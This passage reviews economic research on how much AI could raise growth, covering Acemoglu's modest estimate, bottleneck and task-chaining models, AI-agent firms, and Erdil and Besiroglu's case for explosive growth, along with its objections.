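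Forecasts also seem to depend on how a survey frames the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They then ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public forecast directly in the other survey. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or perhaps they allow for obstacles that the model omits.

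Some economists expect a much larger effect than Acemoglu does but reject the most dramatic forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

### What the formula leaves out

The main limit of Acemoglu's method is that it measures only small savings on a fixed set of tasks. In 1900, an economist using it could have estimated what cheaper power was worth to factories, but not what the radio or the refrigerator would be worth. If AI leads to new products, the estimate will leave out most of their value.

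Some of these estimates also leave out faster research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, whose spread raised productivity growth only until everyone had it, and with the microscope, which kept leading to new discoveries. Acemoglu's formula includes only the first kind of effect, as does Aghion and Bunel's, which they acknowledge. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds little by 2030, because it still depends on physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. However, their model leaves out the possibility that research improves AI itself, and they think their result is probably a lower bound.

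The formula is also of little use for estimating the effect of AI that could replace most labour, because such a change would be too large for Hulten's approximation. Economies might grow much faster if they could add AI workers as easily as machines, and the case for explosive growth starts from that possibility.

Acemoglu deliberately kept his ten-year forecast narrow because he thought scientific breakthroughs and other radical changes were unlikely to affect output much in that time. He also doubts that all new uses of AI are beneficial, since tools for manipulating people online could add to GDP while leaving them worse off. He thinks larger gains are possible, but only if the industry puts more effort into giving workers reliable information and less into imitating human conversation.

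The ten-year limit is a better reason for leaving out new medicines, which need long trials, than for leaving out new software. It also rests on a view of AI progress formed in 2024, when the best models could handle only short tasks. Acemoglu has since acknowledged that current models have "impressive capabilities". But in an October 2026 post, reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He argues that people are mistaking goal-driven, autonomous behaviour for intelligence, which he takes to be general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. The post is about AI's dangers and regulation, not growth, but if he is right, models could keep getting better at tasks with clear goals and remain much less useful for work that depends on context.

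## Can steady capability gains cause a sudden economic change?

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, so a slightly better AI system can produce only a slightly larger economic gain. In models where tasks depend on one another, steady progress can have much more abrupt effects.

### Acceleration and jumps

Economic growth can accelerate, meaning its rate keeps rising, or it can jump when capability or cost crosses a threshold. The two may look the same in yearly statistics, but acceleration tends to show up early in the growth figures, while a jump can come without warning.

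Employment in a job can collapse suddenly while the economy's output hardly changes. Suppose people do a certain job for $20 an hour, and AI could do it equally well for $21. Firms have no reason to switch. If the price of AI falls to $19, they all switch. A price cut of about 10% has moved the whole job from people to machines, but firms save only 5%, so the effect on output is small. In practice, adoption lags would spread out even this switch.

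### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits total output however productive the other tasks become. The strength of that limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper, and their output depends increasingly on the tasks that remain expensive.

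Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this idea to estimate what partial automation could achieve. Take an economy made up of many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of labour spread evenly across them. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks and performs them in unlimited quantities at no cost. If output was 1 at the start, it becomes

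output = 1 / (1 − f)².

The square comes from two gains that multiply each other. If AI takes over half the tasks, the freed workers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. That would double output if AI did just enough of the automated tasks to match. But because AI can do an unlimited amount of the automated tasks, they no longer constrain output, which doubles again.

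These figures are an upper bound because they are based on AI doing unlimited work for free. The last column of the table gives the results if limited computing power and equipment let AI do only ten times as much of each automated task as people did before.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI's work is unlimited | Output if AI does ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.3 |
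| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 95% | 400 | 10.3 |

In the top row, AI affects the same share of the economy as in Acemoglu's estimate. The gain is 10%, far above his 0.66%, mainly because AI does the work for free here, whereas in his estimate it saves about a quarter of the labour cost.

Suppose AI automates one more percentage point of tasks every year. With unlimited AI work, output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% in the year after automation reaches 50%. Growth first passes 30% when automation goes from 92% to 93%. The pace of automation never changes, but growth speeds up because each point removes a larger fraction of the work that people still do. A point removes a fiftieth of that work when automation is at 50%, and an eighth when it is at 92%. In this model, growth reaches 30% whenever the share of tasks people still do shrinks by about 12% in a year.

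With the tenfold limit, the same rate of automation never produces growth much above 3% a year. Explosive growth therefore requires abundant computing power as well as broad automation. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, compared with a human workforce of more than 3 billion. Their case for explosive growth depends on that computing capacity rising very quickly.

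### Chains of steps

In most jobs, each step uses the results of the one before, whereas the bottleneck model treats tasks as separate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. AI can carry out several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the final result. A step that a person does by hand breaks the chain and adds another check.

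Suppose a report takes five steps, and AI does all of them perfectly except the third. A person spends half an hour checking steps 1 and 2, an hour doing step 3 by hand, and half an hour checking steps 4 and 5, for a total of two hours. If AI did step 3 as well, it could do all five steps in a row, and the person would do a single half-hour check. If the check failed, the AI would start again, and the person would have to check the new version.

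If AI gets step 3 right less than 25% of the time, the repeated checks take more than two hours on average, so the person keeps doing the step and improvements below that level save no time. At 25%, the two arrangements take equally long. Above 25%, the chain is faster, and the average human time falls to one hour at 50% reliability and half an hour at 100%. If step 3 were automated separately, with its own half-hour check, it would be worth giving to AI only above 50%, so joining the runs halves the threshold.

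At the 25% mark, the person goes from doing part of the work to only checking it. The cost of the report does not jump, because the firm switches when both arrangements cost the same. Demirer and colleagues expect such switches to abruptly change jobs, wages and the demand for labour, after a period in which better AI has little effect. They see this as one possible cause of the productivity J-curve.

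They tested chaining by combining ratings of how suitable tasks are for AI with data on the use of Anthropic's models. The steps people gave to AI tended to be adjacent. In occupations whose AI-suitable steps were scattered across the workflow, AI did a smaller share of the steps. People were also more likely to give AI the same kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. However, a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, so errors in that order could affect all three results. The data also support chaining more strongly than they support the prediction of sudden reorganisation.

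The whole economy may change gradually even if individual firms reorganise suddenly. Firms differ in their workflows and costs, so they reach their switching points at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, these differences make the relationship between inputs and output smooth across the economy. A new model could still push many firms past their switching points at once, because they buy AI from the same few suppliers.

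### AI agents that form their own firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models competition between firms. It separates an AI agent's competence (its skill at tasks such as coding and writing) from its coordination (how well it works with others). In the model, greater competence raises output per worker in firms of every size, while better coordination makes larger firms more productive.

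Human firms eventually become less productive as they grow. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and pursue their own careers. Copies of one AI model could in principle share their complete working state and pursue a common objective. In the paper's worked example, the most productive firm size is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1.

At a coordination score of 0.75, which the example gives to specialist workers, the best firm size is six workers. It rises to 34 at a score of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes. In a very large market, production then concentrates in one giant AI firm. In a smaller market, the AI firm runs out of customers before it can exploit its full advantage, and human firms can survive.

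Sudden job losses can occur without a score above 1. In the model, employment falls gradually when AI replaces people inside mixed firms, but it can fall suddenly when people work in separate human firms that compete with AI firms. In one example, AI's coordination rises steadily from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs.

Wages fall before workers leave human firms. Suppose running an AI agent costs $10 an hour, and a worker in a human firm produces twice as much as an agent in an AI firm. Human firms can then pay up to $20 an hour and still compete. If AI improves until the workers' advantage is only 20%, the most human firms can pay falls to $12. Workers who could earn $11 elsewhere would all stay, but a little more progress would push the wage below $11, and they would all leave. This is why Imas expects AI's impact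 to appear in wages before it appears in employment or market structure.

The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, say that these model results are not forecasts. Current AI agents also seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite one estimate that doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40% to 60%, but output would have to more than double to cross the threshold. They note that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Even beyond the threshold, regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI suppliers could prevent one firm from taking over.

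If the model is right, standard benchmarks could miss the most important change because they usually test one agent at a time. The companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), also emphasizes coordination thresholds. Researchers could test for these thresholds by giving the same work to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 identical agents, with the same computing power per agent, and measuring how output rises with group size.

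### The case for explosive growth

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, count growth as explosive if world output in one year is more than 30% above its previous peak. They give three reasons why AI able to do most human work could cause such growth.

The most important is that people could build AI workers with the proceeds of growth, as they now build machines. A richer economy can buy more factories, but it can't buy a larger human population in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu represent an economy with AI workers by two equations:

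output = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × R^λ.

Here A is technology and K is everything that investment can build, including the computers that run AI workers. R is spending on research, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. The term A^(−φ) represents new ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research spending helps.

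Growth accelerates on its own if β + λ/φ is greater than 1. The term λ/φ measures how strongly technology responds to research spending. Erdil and Besiroglu take it to be about 0.32, an estimate for the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25%. The term β is the share of output's response to inputs that does not come from human work. Human work accounts for about 70% of that response today, so β is roughly 0.3. The sum is about 0.62, so growth does not accelerate on its own.

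If AI could replace all workers, β could be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.32. Doubling every input, including research spending, would double output directly, and better technology would raise it by another 25%, to two and a half times its original level. Investment could then rise by the same factor, and growth would speed up. Taken literally, the equations imply infinite output within a finite time, which is impossible, so they can only describe an acceleration that lasts until something runs out. The acceleration would only require β to be above 0.68, which leaves some room for inputs that investment can't expand.

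The second reason is that, if AI workers are cheap enough, investment alone could increase their number by 30% a year, even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of the hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000 in 2023, based on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be enough for explosive growth if equipment wore out slowly.

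This result depends heavily on how much computation an AI worker needs and on the cost of physical work. The two researchers acknowledge that explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices if an AI worker needed ten times as much computation. Their figure also leaves out robots. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot, and adding one to every AI worker would raise the required investment from 20% of output to 83%. However, much work needs no robot, and both computers and robots could become cheaper.

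The third reason is the one-off gain from automation in the bottleneck model. Automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, but growth would average at least 30% a year only if the increase took less than about 18 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument because the gain could take much longer and nobody knows what share of tasks would remain too expensive to automate.

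### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections. None seems decisive to them, but they give several a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth. The most serious are about regulation, scarce physical inputs, slow automation and AI that people can't trust.

Governments could restrict the training of AI models or require people to supervise their work. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military rewards would make lasting worldwide limits hard to maintain. They cite Britain, which banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out of the country. The example suggests that technology spreads between countries, but it is weaker evidence that governments can't limit its use at home. Hospitals and courts may keep people in charge for decades even if every country has the same AI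 models.

Land, energy and equipment could also run short. By their estimate, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. That leaves room for much more output, but people might not be able to build power stations and factories quickly enough. Their best evidence on speed is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as China's peak, across the whole world, although AI could help with the building.

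Slow automation could spread even an enormous gain in output over decades. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the period between AI's first noticeable economic effects and full automation would last 30 to 40 years at most. Over 35 years, the same gain would mean average growth of 30% a year. They add that growth would be concentrated near the end, when AI automated the last tasks holding back output. Their argument works only if AI eventually automates those tasks.

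Finally, firms may not trust AI with important decisions. Any work people keep for this reason acts as a bottleneck. If such work made up 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were one-third, the bottleneck model would limit the total gain to eightfold. Spread over ten years, that would be about 23% growth a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both numbers pessimistic, but they accept that this combination could prevent explosive growth.

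They conclude that if AI able to do most or all work arrives this century, explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, which they define as 33% to 66%. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low but warn against high confidence, because the prediction relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues published GATE, a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model also accounts for the cost of expanding investment quickly. It connects parts of the argument that the 2023 review treated separately, but its results still depend on how much computing power full automation would take, which nobody knows. That year, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating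 ordinary work throughout the economy, and less from automating research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

### Weak links

Economists who expect slower change often start from the same bottlenecks. In "Past Automation and Future A.I." (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a model in which AI automates both ordinary production and research, and set its parameters from the history of American automation. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that people still do "weak links" because these tasks limit output even when machines do most other work and are improving quickly.

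So an elasticity below 1 supports both a long delay and a late boom. Economists disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their answer on past machines, each of which could do only a narrow range of work. If AI can learn almost any task, that history may be a poor guide. Jones also co-wrote the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, in which growth reaches 15% in the extreme case. Economists can therefore get very different results from similar models by changing the assumed pace of automation.

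In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, such as some arts and hospitality, which the economy could leave to people without slowing growth. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, expanding computing power drives growth. Growth could still be very fast, but only as long as people can keep adding chips and electricity at the same rate.

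Much of the apparent conflict with the modest estimates comes from different starting assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could replace most human labour, while Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is based on AI affecting 4.6% of the economy. Even if AI supplied that 4.6% free and in unlimited amounts, the bottleneck model would predict a one-time gain of about 10%, or roughly 1% a year over a decade. Acemoglu could therefore be right about the next ten years, and Erdil and Besiroglu about what would follow if AI could later do nearly everything else.
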